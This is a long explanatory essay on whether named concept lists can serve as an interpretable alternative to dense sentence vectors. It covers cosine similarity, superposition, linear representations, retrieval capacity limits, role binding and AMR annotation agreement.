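# Concept lists as an interpretable alternative to dense sentence vectors

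## Sentence vectors, concept lists and what it means to interpret them

Software that searches, sorts or compares text has to turn each sentence into a form a computer can calculate with. Most current systems do this with a neural network, which outputs a dense sentence vector (also called a sentence embedding). This is a fixed-length list of numbers, usually several hundred or a few thousand, nearly all of them non-zero. These vectors work well in practice, but their individual numbers have no stated meaning, so an engineer who looks at the 200th one learns nothing about the sentence.

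A concept list, the obvious alternative to a sentence vector, describes a sentence by named items, such as its subject, topic or tense, each marked present or absent or given a score. If a model worked from such a list, a person could read it to see what information the model had extracted from the text. It is harder to say whether this would make the model easier to explain and inspect, and what the list would lose that the vector keeps.

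### From a sentence to a vector

The network that computes the vector is called an encoder. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) describes the next two steps. A stack of layers repeatedly recalculates the tokens' numbers, so that "bank" can end up with different numbers beside "river" than beside "loan". The encoder then combines all the token vectors into a single vector that is the same size however long the text is, often by averaging them position by position.

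To compare two texts, a program compares their vectors. The usual score is cosine similarity. The program multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives the dot product, and then divides by the product of the two vectors' lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The score is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Three short sentences will serve as examples from here on:

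- A: "The nurse thanked the doctor."
- B: "The doctor thanked the nurse."
- C: "The nurse will thank the doctor."

Suppose a made-up encoder produces only three numbers per sentence and gives A the vector (2, 1, 2), B the vector (2, 2, 1) and C the vector (1, 2, 2). Each vector has length √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3. The dot product of A and B is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, so their cosine similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89. The dot product of A and C is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, which gives the same similarity. B reverses who did the thanking and C moves the thanking into the future, but the scores don't show what changed. Real scores have this problem too. Opitz and colleagues point out that a high score may reflect shared meaning, a loosely related subject, relevance to a query, or just many words in common.

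A vector of numbers can be easy to interpret. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, recall that Osgood and colleagues described words in 1957 by pleasantness, emotional intensity and degree of control. On scales of that kind, "heartbreak" gets 2.5, 5.7 and 3.6, and anyone can check those ratings against their own sense of the word. Another kind of readable vector counts neighbouring words. One entry records how often "pie" appears near the word, another how often "computer" does, and so on for a vocabulary of perhaps 10,000 to 50,000 words. Every entry has a plain meaning, though most are zero, which is why such vectors are called sparse.

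Dense vectors displaced count vectors because they gave better results. Jurafsky and Martin say this holds in every language-processing task, but add that the reasons are not fully understood. One suspected reason is that a count vector has separate entries for "car" and "automobile", with nothing to connect them. A list of named concepts has the same problem unless somebody decides in advance that "doctor" and "physician" are the same concept.

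Speed was another advantage of sentence vectors. BERT, a language network from 2018, compared two sentences by processing them together. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) reports that finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences this way takes about 50 million computations, or about 65 hours. Its modified version of BERT encodes each sentence separately and compares the stored vectors by cosine, which cut the time to about five seconds. Concept lists could probably keep that advantage, since a program can also compute each list once and store it, but matching the accuracy of sentence vectors is harder.

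### A proposal to read the network's ideas

The Effective Altruism Forum post "Beyond Meta: Large Concept Models Will Win" makes the boldest case for concepts. It calls Meta's Large Concept Model, a language model that predicts the next sentence's vector instead of the next token, "a huge leap for safety and explainability". The post argues that if people know the ideas inside a network, they can explain why it behaves as it does, which would let them detect malicious intentions before any harm follows.

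The post wrongly calls SONAR, the component that supplies the "concepts" in Meta's system, a "concept-thesaurus", a "corpus" and a "dataset". SONAR is an encoder with a matching decoder. Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023), in *SONAR*, describe its output as one fixed-size vector per sentence, which for text is the average of the token vectors. That vector has 1,024 entries, according to *How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?* (2024), and none of them has a name. Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024), in *Large Concept Models*, explicitly assume that "a concept corresponds to a sentence", so Meta's concept is a dense sentence vector. The post partly acknowledges this when it says that a whole sentence becomes a high-dimensional vector.

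The post itself suggests dropping SONAR and letting the network learn its concepts from a signal the post calls drift. The network encodes a sentence as a vector, decodes the vector back into words, encodes those words, and repeats. If the vector changes along the way, the concept is blurry, and training should penalise the change. The network would then build a hierarchy of stable concepts through several layers, from words up to whole essays.

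Drift is a poor guide to whether a concept is good. An encoder that gave every sentence the same vector would show no drift, and Duquenne and colleagues discuss this kind of collapse as a known hazard of training that only pulls vectors together. Copying is another way to keep drift low. When the researchers added plain reconstruction of the input to SONAR's translation training, the network reproduced its input almost perfectly, scoring near 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap. But the vectors became much worse at representing meaning, and the error rate on a hard test of matching sentences with their translations rose from 19.6% to 65.7%.

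Even if drift training did produce stable vectors, a person would still need to learn what each one stands for, and the post never explains how. The safety argument depends on names, so the version worth examining replaces the vector entirely with named concepts.

### The same sentences as lists

| | Toy vector | Unordered concept list | Structured concept list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1, 2) | nurse, doctor, thanking, past | subject: nurse; object: doctor; relation: thank; tense: past; topic: health care |
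| B | (2, 2, 1) | nurse, doctor, thanking, past | subject: doctor; object: nurse; relation: thank; tense: past; topic: health care |
| C | (1, 2, 2) | nurse, doctor, thanking, future | subject: nurse; object: doctor; relation: thank; tense: future; topic: health care |

The unordered list is the same for A and B because it does not record who thanked whom. The structured list does, which makes comparison much more informative than a cosine score. For example, a program can report that A and C differ only in tense. Some entries are less certain than they look. Another annotator could just as reasonably choose "gratitude" instead of "health care" as the topic of sentence A.

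### Readable, faithful, complete

If a program displays one of these lists beside each of its decisions, three properties determine how far the list explains the decision. A list can have one of them without the others.

A representation is readable if a person can tell what a unit stands for from the unit's name. "Tense: past" meets this test. An exact definition can still fail it. For example, defining a unit as a weighted sum of 1,024 other numbers would not help someone who wants to know why the program treated a sentence as it did.

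Faithfulness also requires that the unit track the named concept and that the model use that concept to produce its output. A unit labelled "past tense" might be on for A and B and off for C. The label fits all three sentences, but the unit may only be responding to the absence of the word "will". In that case, "The nurse thanks the doctor" would also switch it on, although that sentence is in the present tense. A unit can also track tense correctly without the model using it. For example, a program that sorts hospital messages into "done" and "to do" might show the tense of each message but sort by the sender's name. Correcting the tense label would then not change how the message is sorted.

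Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility, or how convincing it is to people. Readers tend to notice plausibility, which can mislead them. The paper imagines a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached those answers. For a judge who relies on a prediction of reoffending, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people's opinions of an explanation cannot establish whether it is faithful. They also doubt that any method will ever be strictly faithful, and would rather have researchers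 measure how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs.

The last property is completeness, which means that nothing outside the named concepts affects the output. Suppose a program shows the same unordered list for sentences A and B, but correctly answers the question "Who did the thanking?" with "the nurse" for A and "the doctor" for B. Something outside the list must have made the difference, so the list is incomplete, even though each item on it may be readable and faithful.

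A list can say too little about a sentence and still be complete in the sense used here. A program that used only the unordered list would be complete in this sense, but it would have to give A and B the same answer. Its designer could fix the mistake by also giving the program the dense vector, but the list would then no longer account for everything the program does. A richer list that includes roles could separate A and B without the dense vector, but it would only capture distinctions that somebody thought to include.

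Erasure tests provide some evidence about these properties. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two from earlier work. The first removes the features ranked highest in an explanation and measures how much the output changes, which helps show whether the model uses those features. The second keeps only those features and checks whether the output stays about the same, which is closer to a test of completeness.

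The safety argument in the forum post works only if an inspector looking for malicious intentions can understand the labels, the labels correctly describe what the network is doing, and they cover any such intentions. A list that is readable but inaccurate or incomplete might even do harm, because it would look reassuring.

### Where a concept list can come from

One way to get a concept list is to annotate the text, either by hand or with a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence. *PropNet* (Yang, 2025) uses a parser. It splits a sentence into propositions with no more than one verb each, then uses the parser's labels to fill eight slots: action, subject, object, where, auxiliary object, goal, reason and source. For "A young man is playing an instrument in the garden", the subject is "man", the object is "instrument" and the place is "garden". "Young" is attached to "man"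 as an attribute, and empty slots are marked "unknown". Sentence A would fill three slots and leave five unknown. None of the eight slots is for tense, so A and C are identical on those slots alone. Yang calls the network "purely white-box" but reports a large gap between it and the leading embedding models on tests that compare a system's similarity scores with human ratings.

Large language models can also annotate texts. In the question-based embeddings that Opitz and colleagues describe, a language model answers a fixed set of yes/no questions about a text, such as whether it is about sports, and each answer becomes one entry of the vector. Whether a person or a model produces it, the resulting list describes the text. It explains a model's behaviour only if that model takes the list as its input.

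Other researchers leave the encoder unchanged, which preserves its performance, and translate its vector into concepts afterwards. They may train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as tense from the frozen vector. Another option is a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the vector as a few active units out of many and reconstructs the vector from them. But with both methods, the concept names come from outside the model. If a probe can predict tense from a vector, the vector contains that information, but the model may not use it.

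The most ambitious option is to train a model to use named concepts from the start. In a concept bottleneck, the model's prediction has to pass through a layer of named concept scores. *Scaling inherently interpretable language models*, from Guide Labs, presents Steerling-8B, a language model that the company says traces its output to human-understandable concepts, input tokens and training data. The company also says that its training recipe scales with capability and does not work against it. Such a design has a better claim to faithfulness than labels added later, but Jacovi and Goldberg would still want it tested. Their cautionary example is attention, the mechanism by which a network weighs some tokens more heavily than others. Researchers had treated attention weights as a built-in explanation of a model's behavior until experiments cast doubt on whether the weights reflected its reasoning.

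## Theoretical arguments about coordinates, capacity and word roles

Nobody has assigned meanings to the individual numbers in a dense sentence vector, and there is a mathematical reason to doubt that researchers could discover any. Search programs compare sentence vectors mainly by their dot products and cosines, and these scores stay the same when all the vectors are rotated together, even though the rotation can change every number.

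### Rotation and rescaling

The vectors u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8) each have length 1, so their dot product, 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, is also their cosine similarity. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.14, 0.99). The new dot product is 0.71 × (−0.14) + 0.71 × 0.99, which is again 0.6 apart from rounding.

The same holds in any number of dimensions. For any rotation matrix R, RᵀR is the identity matrix, so (Ru) · (Rv) = uᵀRᵀRv = u · v. Applying R to all of an encoder's outputs would therefore leave its search results unchanged.

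Suppose someone claims that the first coordinate measures past tense. Its value is 1 for u and 0.6 for v before the rotation, and 0.71 and −0.14 afterwards. The similarity scores give no reason to prefer one pair of values to the other. Explaining a single similarity score coordinate by coordinate has the same weakness, because the first coordinate contributes the whole 0.6 before the rotation and about −0.10 after it.

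This argument only rules out similarity as a source of meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that other parts of a network can favour particular axes. For example, if a layer sets every negative coordinate to zero, rotating its input changes the result, so training may line concepts up with coordinates. Without such a step, the next layer's weights can undo the rotation, and the network computes what it did before. Designers can also assign meanings to the coordinates, as they do in question-based embeddings. Rotating these embeddings would preserve the cosine similarities between them, but the coordinates would no longer have their assigned meanings.

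Rescaling is a separate problem that affects the similarity scores themselves. A recommender system might learn a vector for each user and each film, and predict a user's interest in a film from the dot product of their vectors. Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine similarity is 0. If the system triples the first coordinate of every film and divides the first coordinate of every user by three, all its predictions stay the same, but the two films become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.8. If it instead divides the films' first coordinates by three and triples the users', the similarity is −0.8.

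Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, prove that one common way of training such systems leaves this scale arbitrary. In an extreme case, a permitted scale makes the cosine between any two different items zero. Another common training method penalises the size of the user vectors and item vectors separately, which fixes the scale and makes the cosines unique. The proofs cover only linear models, but Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems.

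A reply, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026), attributes the ambiguity to the mismatch between training on dot products and then comparing by cosine. It proves that the ambiguity disappears if an appropriate training method keeps every vector at length 1. A sentence encoder trained on cosine scores should therefore avoid the rescaling problem, but it still has the rotation problem, because rotation leaves lengths unchanged.

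In the film example, changing the scale alters the cosine, but the second coordinate stays positive for one film and negative for the other, so a simple classifier could always tell them apart. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives the general rule that any reversible linear change of coordinates preserves what a linear probe can read, as long as the probe's weights change to match. Only rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale preserve the cosine between two directions.

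### More concepts than dimensions

Researchers can replace arbitrary axes with better ones. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) uses independent component analysis, a statistical method for finding axes whose values vary independently. On the new axes most values are close to zero, which makes each axis easier to interpret, and the cosine becomes a sum of similarities along interpretable axes. But if a vector holds more concepts than it has dimensions, no choice of axes can give every concept its own.

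Elhage and colleagues built a very small network to find out when this happens. Its input x works like an idealised concept list, with one entry per concept (they say "feature"). Each entry is zero with a set probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the input into a shorter vector and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction that represents one concept in the short vector h. To read a concept back, the network takes the dot product of h with that concept's direction and adds an adjustment b. ReLU then replaces negative results with zero. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt list, more heavily for more important concepts.

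How many of five concepts a network stores in two dimensions depends on how often the concepts occur. When all five are always present, the network stores only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each is absent 80% of the time, it stores four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each is absent 90% of the time, it stores all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues call storing more concepts than there are dimensions "superposition".

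An idealised pentagon, with five arrows of length 1 spaced 72 degrees apart, shows why rarity matters. If only the first concept is present, its own reading is 1, its two neighbours' readings are 0.31 and the other two are −0.81. ReLU removes the negative readings, and an adjustment of −0.31 removes the false positives, though it also lowers the correct reading to 0.69. If the first and third concepts are present together, their arrows add up to a shorter arrow that points in the direction of the second concept. After the same adjustment and ReLU, the network gives a weak reading for the second concept and zero for the two that are present.

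Such collisions are uncommon if concepts are rare. If five independent concepts are each present 10% of the time, two or more occur together in about 8% of cases. At 20%, this rises to about 26%. Allowing occasional errors lets a network store more concepts. The filtering step is essential, since Elhage and colleagues found that the same network without ReLU never stores more concepts than it has dimensions.

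High-dimensional vectors have much more room than this pentagon. A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. If sentence encoders use superposition, a single coordinate will respond to many unrelated concepts, and looking for one that means "past tense" is the wrong approach. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their findings carry over to real networks, so the toy model shows that superposition can happen but not that any particular encoder uses it.

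### Readable directions

The toy network's designers built it to give every concept a direction. According to the linear representation hypothesis, real networks also represent concepts as directions in their vector space, so that a vector is roughly a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by how strongly the concept is present.

If concepts correspond to directions, a dense vector can be readable even though its individual coordinates are not. Suppose that v = (0.6, 0.8) is the past-tense direction and u = (1, 0) is a sentence vector. The sentence's past-tense reading is their dot product, 0.6. Rotating both vectors together changes their coordinates but not this reading. Averaging also preserves the directions. In *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025) point out that if each token vector is a weighted sum of concept directions,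 the average of the token vectors is a sum of the same directions with averaged weights. Sparse autoencoders, which are meant to find such directions without labelled examples, depend on the same idea.

The best-known formal treatment is *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, by Park, Choe and Veitch (2024). It defines a concept as something that can change in a text while everything else stays the same, such as tense or the gender of a noun. It then proves that a suitable inner product, a generalised dot product, unifies three ideas that researchers had used loosely: that pairs such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman" should differ by vectors that point the same way, that a linear probe should be able to measure the concept, and that adding the concept's direction to a vector should change the model's output.

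In an Effective Altruism Forum summary, Strad describes the accompanying experiments on the language model LLaMA-2. For nearly all of the 27 concepts tested, the differences between paired words pointed in roughly the same direction. The model completed "He is the" with "king", and adding the direction from "man" to "woman" changed the completion to "queen" without affecting capitalization. Directions for unrelated concepts were also close to perpendicular, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because two random directions in a high-dimensional space usually are too.

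Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that whether the hypothesis holds depends on how strongly it is stated. The strong version, that networks represent every concept as a single direction, is false. Some language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. Many experiments support the weak version, that some concepts have directions, but finding a direction for one concept in one model doesn't guarantee finding one for other concepts or models. Even the LLaMA-2 experiments found no direction for the relation between a whole and its parts. The theorems by Park and colleagues apply only to the last layer of a model that predicts the next token, so they do not automatically cover sentence encoders.

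In one experiment from the survey, researchers trained linear probes on a network that had learned the board game Othello. The probes were right only 62–75% of the time about whether a piece was black or white, but 99% of the time about whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The network had a readable direction for ownership rather than for the more obvious concept of colour. An annotator's concept list could similarly miss the concepts a network uses.

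A vector can also contain a concept that a linear probe can't read. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes the claim that a vector is a sum of concept directions from the claim that a linear probe can recover each concept from that sum. People often treat these as one claim. Suppose there are m possible concepts and at most k of them are present in any text. A non-linear decoder can recover them from a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k), while a linear decoder needs a number that grows roughly with k².

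For 20 concepts out of 10,000, the first formula gives about 124 dimensions. For linear decoding, Garg and colleagues' lower and upper bounds give about 830 and 3,700. These figures leave out constant factors, so they can't be used to set the size of a real encoder. But they show that a linear probe can miss a concept that the vector does encode, because the vector has too few dimensions for linear decoding.

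### Which sets of documents a vector can return

Another theoretical result is about search, though it is easy to mistake for one about interpretability. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) consider a search engine that represents each query and each of n documents as a vector of length 1. The engine returns the k documents whose vectors have the highest dot products with the query vector. The paper examines how many dimensions the vectors need so that, for every possible set of k documents, some query returns that set, with each document in it scoring at least 2γ higher than every document outside it.

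The proof is short. Take two different sets. One document belongs only to the first set and another belongs only to the second. The query for the first set must score the first document higher by 2γ, and the query for the second set must do the opposite. Two almost identical queries could not do both, so the queries must be at least 2γ apart. Only a limited number of points that far apart fit on a sphere in d dimensions. If C(n, k) is the number of possible sets, this gives

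C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

With a margin of γ = 0.1, returning every set of 100 out of 10,000 documents needs at least 233 dimensions, and returning every set of 1,000 needs at least 1,354. SONAR, the encoder in Meta's Large Concept Model, has 1,024 dimensions, which would not be enough for the second task. Returning every set is a demanding standard, though, since most sets match no question anyone would ask. The bounds also depend heavily on the margin. Weller and colleagues note that without it, about 2k dimensions are enough to return every set of k documents, however large the collection, if the numbers have unlimited precision.

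They also built a dataset called LIMIT, in which documents list things a person likes and queries ask who likes a particular thing. In a version with 46 documents, each query has two correct answers, and the queries cover nearly every possible pair of documents. The best embedding models they tested ranked fewer than 60% of the correct documents in the top two. Yet when the researchers skipped the encoder and adjusted the vectors directly, 12 dimensions were enough for a perfect score. The models had far more dimensions, so a shortage of dimensions cannot explain their failure on this version. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) cites independent work that also finds geometry is not the main difficulty in LIMIT, and reports the same pattern on more realistic benchmarks.

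The theorem limits capacity, not interpretability, because the inequality holds whatever the coordinates stand for. A vector of 200 named concept scores, scaled to length 1 and compared by cosine, could not return every set of 100 out of 10,000 documents at that margin either. Adding dimensions could fix this, but the new dimensions would not automatically be interpretable.

Long sparse vectors do have an advantage here. The keyword-search method BM25, which in effect gives each word its own dimension, ranked 97.8% of the correct documents in the top two on the 46-document version of LIMIT. But when Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for one of the neural encoders. A concept list that merges synonyms would keep the high dimensionality and avoid that fall.

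### Who did what to whom

A more basic limit is that a concept list without structure does not record each word's role. "The nurse thanked the doctor" and "The doctor thanked the nurse" share the same unordered list, so a program that works only from that list cannot tell who thanked whom.

Averaging word vectors has the same problem. Sentences A and B contain the same words, so they would have the same average if each word had one fixed vector. An encoder can distinguish them only because its layers adjust each token's vector to the surrounding words before averaging. Experiments with swapped roles can test how well real encoders do this.

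A structured list avoids the problem by pairing each concept with a role, such as nurse/subject and doctor/object for sentence A. The pairs can come in any order without confusing the two sentences. In 1990 Paul Smolensky proposed a way to do this with vectors, the tensor product representation, which *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) explains step by step. Each concept, or "filler", and each role has its own vector. The tensor product multiplies each number in the filler vector by each number in the role vector and arranges the results in a grid. The sum of the grids for all the pairs represents the sentence.

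For a small example, let nurse be (1, 2), doctor (3, 1), subject (1, 0) and object (0, 1). With fillers running down the grid and roles across it, the pairs in sentence A give:

| | subject column | object column |
|---|---|---|
| nurse as subject | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| doctor as object | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| sum for sentence A | 1, 2 | 3, 1 |
| sum for sentence B | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |

Adding the two noun vectors would give (4, 3) for both sentences, but the grids differ. To find the subject of A, a program multiplies the grid by the subject vector and gets (1, 2), the vector for nurse. This recovery is exact whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If subject and object had the same vector, the grids for A and B would be identical.

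The drawback of tensor products is their size. Suppose there are eight roles, as many as the slots in Yang's PropNet. Eight independent role vectors must have at least eight entries each, so a filler vector of 1,024 numbers needs a grid of at least 1,024 × 8 = 8,192 numbers. Sentences can also contain other sentences, as in "The manager said that the nurse thanked the doctor". *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* (2020) describes how a whole tensor product can serve as the filler for another role. With the same eight roles, this raises the minimum to 65,536 numbers.

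One more compact way to combine the filler and role vectors is to multiply them entry by entry, which gives a result no longer than either vector. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) tested this on sequences of digits. With vectors of 20 numbers, entry-by-entry multiplication was ineffective, while the full tensor product worked. With 60 numbers, it did about as well as the tensor product, and 60 is still far fewer than the 400 numbers in a 20-by-20 grid. A compact dense vector can therefore hold roles, but a person could no longer read the subject from one part of it.

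A written list avoids most of this storage. A program can store one of eight roles in three bits, so labelling 20 items adds only 60 bits. The large grids come from binding roles by vector arithmetic, which keeps comparison as simple as a dot product. A structured list that isn't converted to a vector needs a separate rule for comparing roles, such as how much swapping the subject and object lowers the similarity of two otherwise identical sentences.

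### Counting the information

A short concept list can hold less information than a dense vector. If a list marks exactly 20 concepts from a fixed vocabulary of 10,000, there are C(10,000, 20) possible lists. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 205, so each list carries at most about 205 bits. A vector of 1,024 numbers stored at 16 bits each takes up 16,384 bits, about 80 times as many.

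That ratio greatly exaggerates the difference in useful content. An encoder always gives the same sentence the same vector, so the vector cannot contain more information about the sentence than the sentence itself does. Choosing a word freely from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, so 20 words take about 312 bits. Real sentences contain less information because grammar and meaning make some words predictable. Sentence A has five words, so it contains at most about 78 bits, far fewer than the 16,384 bits in its vector.

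Similarity search cannot use every bit either, since two vectors that differ only in the last digit of each number give almost the same scores. Weller and colleagues' inequality gives a rough estimate of how many bits it can use. With γ = 0.1, each dimension contributes at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, to the number of document sets that queries can reliably pick out. The upper limit for 1,024 dimensions is therefore about 3,540 bits, though real encoders may fall below it.

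The 205 bits are also a maximum, because concepts tend to occur together. Once a list contains "nurse", adding "health care" provides little new information. Neither count measures which information is kept. A vector might use its capacity for word choice and style, while a much smaller list keeps the tense and subject that a user needs. The vector could just as easily be more useful if the user needs something outside the 10,000 concepts.

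It is therefore mathematically possible for a dense vector to hold readable concepts and word roles, but only experiments can show whether training put them there and whether a model uses the concepts that a probe can find in its vectors. The 205-bit count for lists also depends on an untested assumption that each sentence has a definite set of 20 concepts. If two careful annotators would choose different sets for the same sentence, some of those bits would describe the annotator's choices rather than the text.

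## Annotation studies on whether people and parsers agree about the concepts in a text

Linguists have measured how often annotators choose different concepts for the same sentence when they follow detailed written rules for structured concept lists. One widely used scheme is Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which Banarescu and colleagues introduced in 2013. According to *Survey of Abstract Meaning Representation* (2025), AMR captures "who is doing what to whom", which an unordered list loses.

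### How AMR represents a sentence

AMR represents a sentence as a graph, in which the nodes are concepts and the labelled links between them are relations. To annotate sentence A, "The nurse thanked the doctor", an annotator starts with the main event and looks up "thank" in PropBank, a catalogue of verb senses. The sense thank-01 becomes the top node. The annotator then adds nodes for the nurse and the doctor and links each to the event with a numbered role that PropBank defines for that verb. ARG0 is the person who gives thanks and ARG1 is the person who receives them. In AMR's usual notation, the result is:

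```
(t / thank-01
   :ARG0 (n / nurse)
   :ARG1 (d / doctor))
```

The letters t, n and d only identify the nodes. The graph for sentence B, "The doctor thanked the nurse", has the same three concepts with the two roles swapped.

Some role labels are hard to read without the catalogue, because the numbers mean different things for different verbs. For example, ARG2 is the reason for the thanks with thank-01, but with describe-01 it is what the speaker describes something as.

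AMR is designed to leave out much of a sentence's grammar. *Evaluation of Finetuned Large Language Models in Abstract Meaning Representation Parsing* (Ho, 2025) gives "The man described the mission as a disaster" and "As the man described it, the mission was a disaster" as an example of two sentences with the same graph. AMR's annotation rules also drop tense, plurals and articles, so "eats", "ate" and "will eat" all become eat-01. Sentence C, "The nurse will thank the doctor", therefore has the same graph as A, and so does "Nurses thank doctors". The designers left this information out to keep the work manageable for human annotators, but as a result a program can't use the graph to determine whether the thanking has happened yet.

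Uniform Meaning Representation (UMR), an extension of AMR meant for many languages, restores some of what AMR drops. *SETUP* (Markle, Gutierrez Bach and Wein, 2025) lists tense, aspect, modality and scope among UMR's additions. Aspect is how an event unfolds, such as whether it is finished or still going on, and modality covers how certain it is. UMR also links events across sentences, and this document-level annotation includes temporal relations (Zeman and Gamba, 2026, *Word Alignment-Based Evaluation of Uniform Meaning Representations*). An annotator can place the thanking in A before the time of writing and the thanking in C after it, so the two sentences no longer have the same representation.

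The extra detail also gives annotators more to disagree about. *Enhancing Structured Meaning Representations with Aspect Classification* (2026) describes manual aspect annotation as slow, error-prone and highly sensitive to the annotator's interpretation.

### Scoring agreement with Smatch

The usual score for comparing two graphs comes from Cai and Knight (2013), in *Smatch*. It breaks each graph into triples, which are small statements about a node or a link. Sentence A has five:

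instance(t, thank-01), instance(n, nurse), instance(d, doctor), ARG0(t, n), ARG1(t, d)

A program pairs the nodes of one graph with the nodes of the other and counts the triples that match. Precision P is the matching share of the second graph's triples, and recall R is the matching share of the first graph's. The two combine into a single number:

F = 2PR / (P + R)

Smatch is the highest F-score that any one-to-one pairing of the nodes can produce. Cai and Knight compare "the boy wants to go", which has six triples, with "the boy wants the football", which has five. The best pairing matches four triples, so precision is 4/5, recall is 4/6 and the Smatch score is 0.73.

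Suppose one annotator draws the correct graph for sentence A and another reverses the roles. If the program pairs nurse with nurse and doctor with doctor, all three concepts match but neither role does, so the score is 3/5, or 0.6. If it pairs the nodes by role, thank-01 and both roles match but the nouns don't, and the score is again 0.6. The disagreement is about roles under the first pairing and about nouns under the second, so readers can't tell from the score alone what went wrong.

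Zeman and Gamba similarly object that Smatch pairs as many nodes as it can, even unrelated ones that happen to share an attribute. In their invented example, two annotators draw different graphs for "You are the manager of the business", and Smatch pairs the person addressed in one graph with the speaker in the other. Zeman and Gamba propose instead pairing nodes that the annotators have linked to the same word. On 209 English sentences that a program had converted into UMR, their measure gave a score of 0.25, compared with 0.32 from Smatch.

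Smatch can also be high when all the concept names are wrong. Dan (2026), in *Scoring Both Directions*, tested this on Minimal Recursion Semantics (MRS), another graph notation for meaning, by replacing every concept name in the correct graphs with nonsense. The graphs still scored 79.2 out of 100 because so much of their structure matched. The effect would be smaller for the AMR graph of sentence A, which would score 40 on the same scale because only two of its five triples are links. Still, a good Smatch score doesn't guarantee that the names are right, and the names make a concept list readable.

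### How far annotators and parsers agree

Cai and Knight had four annotators draw AMR graphs for 20 *Wall Street Journal* sentences, in five batches, and then agree on a consensus graph for each. Scores between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.68 to 0.88 per batch and averaged 0.78. The average score against the consensus was 0.83, which overstates their agreement because they had all helped write the consensus. *A Type-coherent, Expressive Representation as an Initial Step to Language Understanding* (2019) cites the same 0.83 for newswire and 0.79 for web text, and reports that an AMR graph took about ten minutes per sentence.

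Parsers now match reference graphs about as closely as those annotators matched their consensus. In *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?*, Kumar, Ozaki and colleagues (2026) ran six parsers on the 1,898 test sentences of AMR 3.0, a standard collection of annotated English. The parsers scored from 0.769 to 0.845, and SPRING scored highest. Ho cites 0.854 as the best published result.

Parser scores do not show that parsers understand sentences as well as people do. Parsers and people were tested on different sentences, and a parser can learn the project's conventions in great detail from the more than 55,000 training graphs in AMR 3.0.

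General-purpose language models do very badly without this training. When Kumar and colleagues instructed Qwen3-32B and Ministral-14B to write AMR graphs directly, the models scored 0.12 and 0.09. A much smaller model, LLaMA-3.2 with three billion parameters, reached 0.804 after Ho trained it on AMR graphs. It still did worse on complicated sentences. On a larger set of graphs produced by other parsers, its score fell from 0.90 for graphs two links deep to 0.73 for graphs eleven links deep.

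Dan tested stronger models, though on MRS instead of AMR. Given three worked examples, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote graphs for 998 sentences. It scored 65.5 out of 100 on a measure that does check the concept names, compared with 91.0 for a parser built on the hand-written grammar that produced the reference graphs. The parser had an advantage because its developers had tuned it on these same texts. But Opus reproduced the whole graph exactly for only 1.4% of sentences, while the parser did so for 50.5%.

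Many of Opus's errors concerned the grammar's conventions more than the meaning of the sentence. For example, a model might write find_v_1 where the grammar has find_v_mental, its label for another sense of "find". Opus gave 74% of the concepts their exact names, but scored 84 out of 100 when Dan compared only the base words. Its missing links between concepts were more serious. Even between correctly named concepts, Opus recovered only 84% of the links, compared with 95% for the grammar's parser.

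Opus did well at the reverse task, writing sentences from MRS graphs. Its sentences matched the originals about as closely as those of a system trained on roughly a million examples, with word-overlap scores of 76.3 and 77.2 respectively. A model can evidently use much of the information in a graph without being able to write the notation reliably, so a low parsing score is weak evidence that it has missed the meaning of a sentence.

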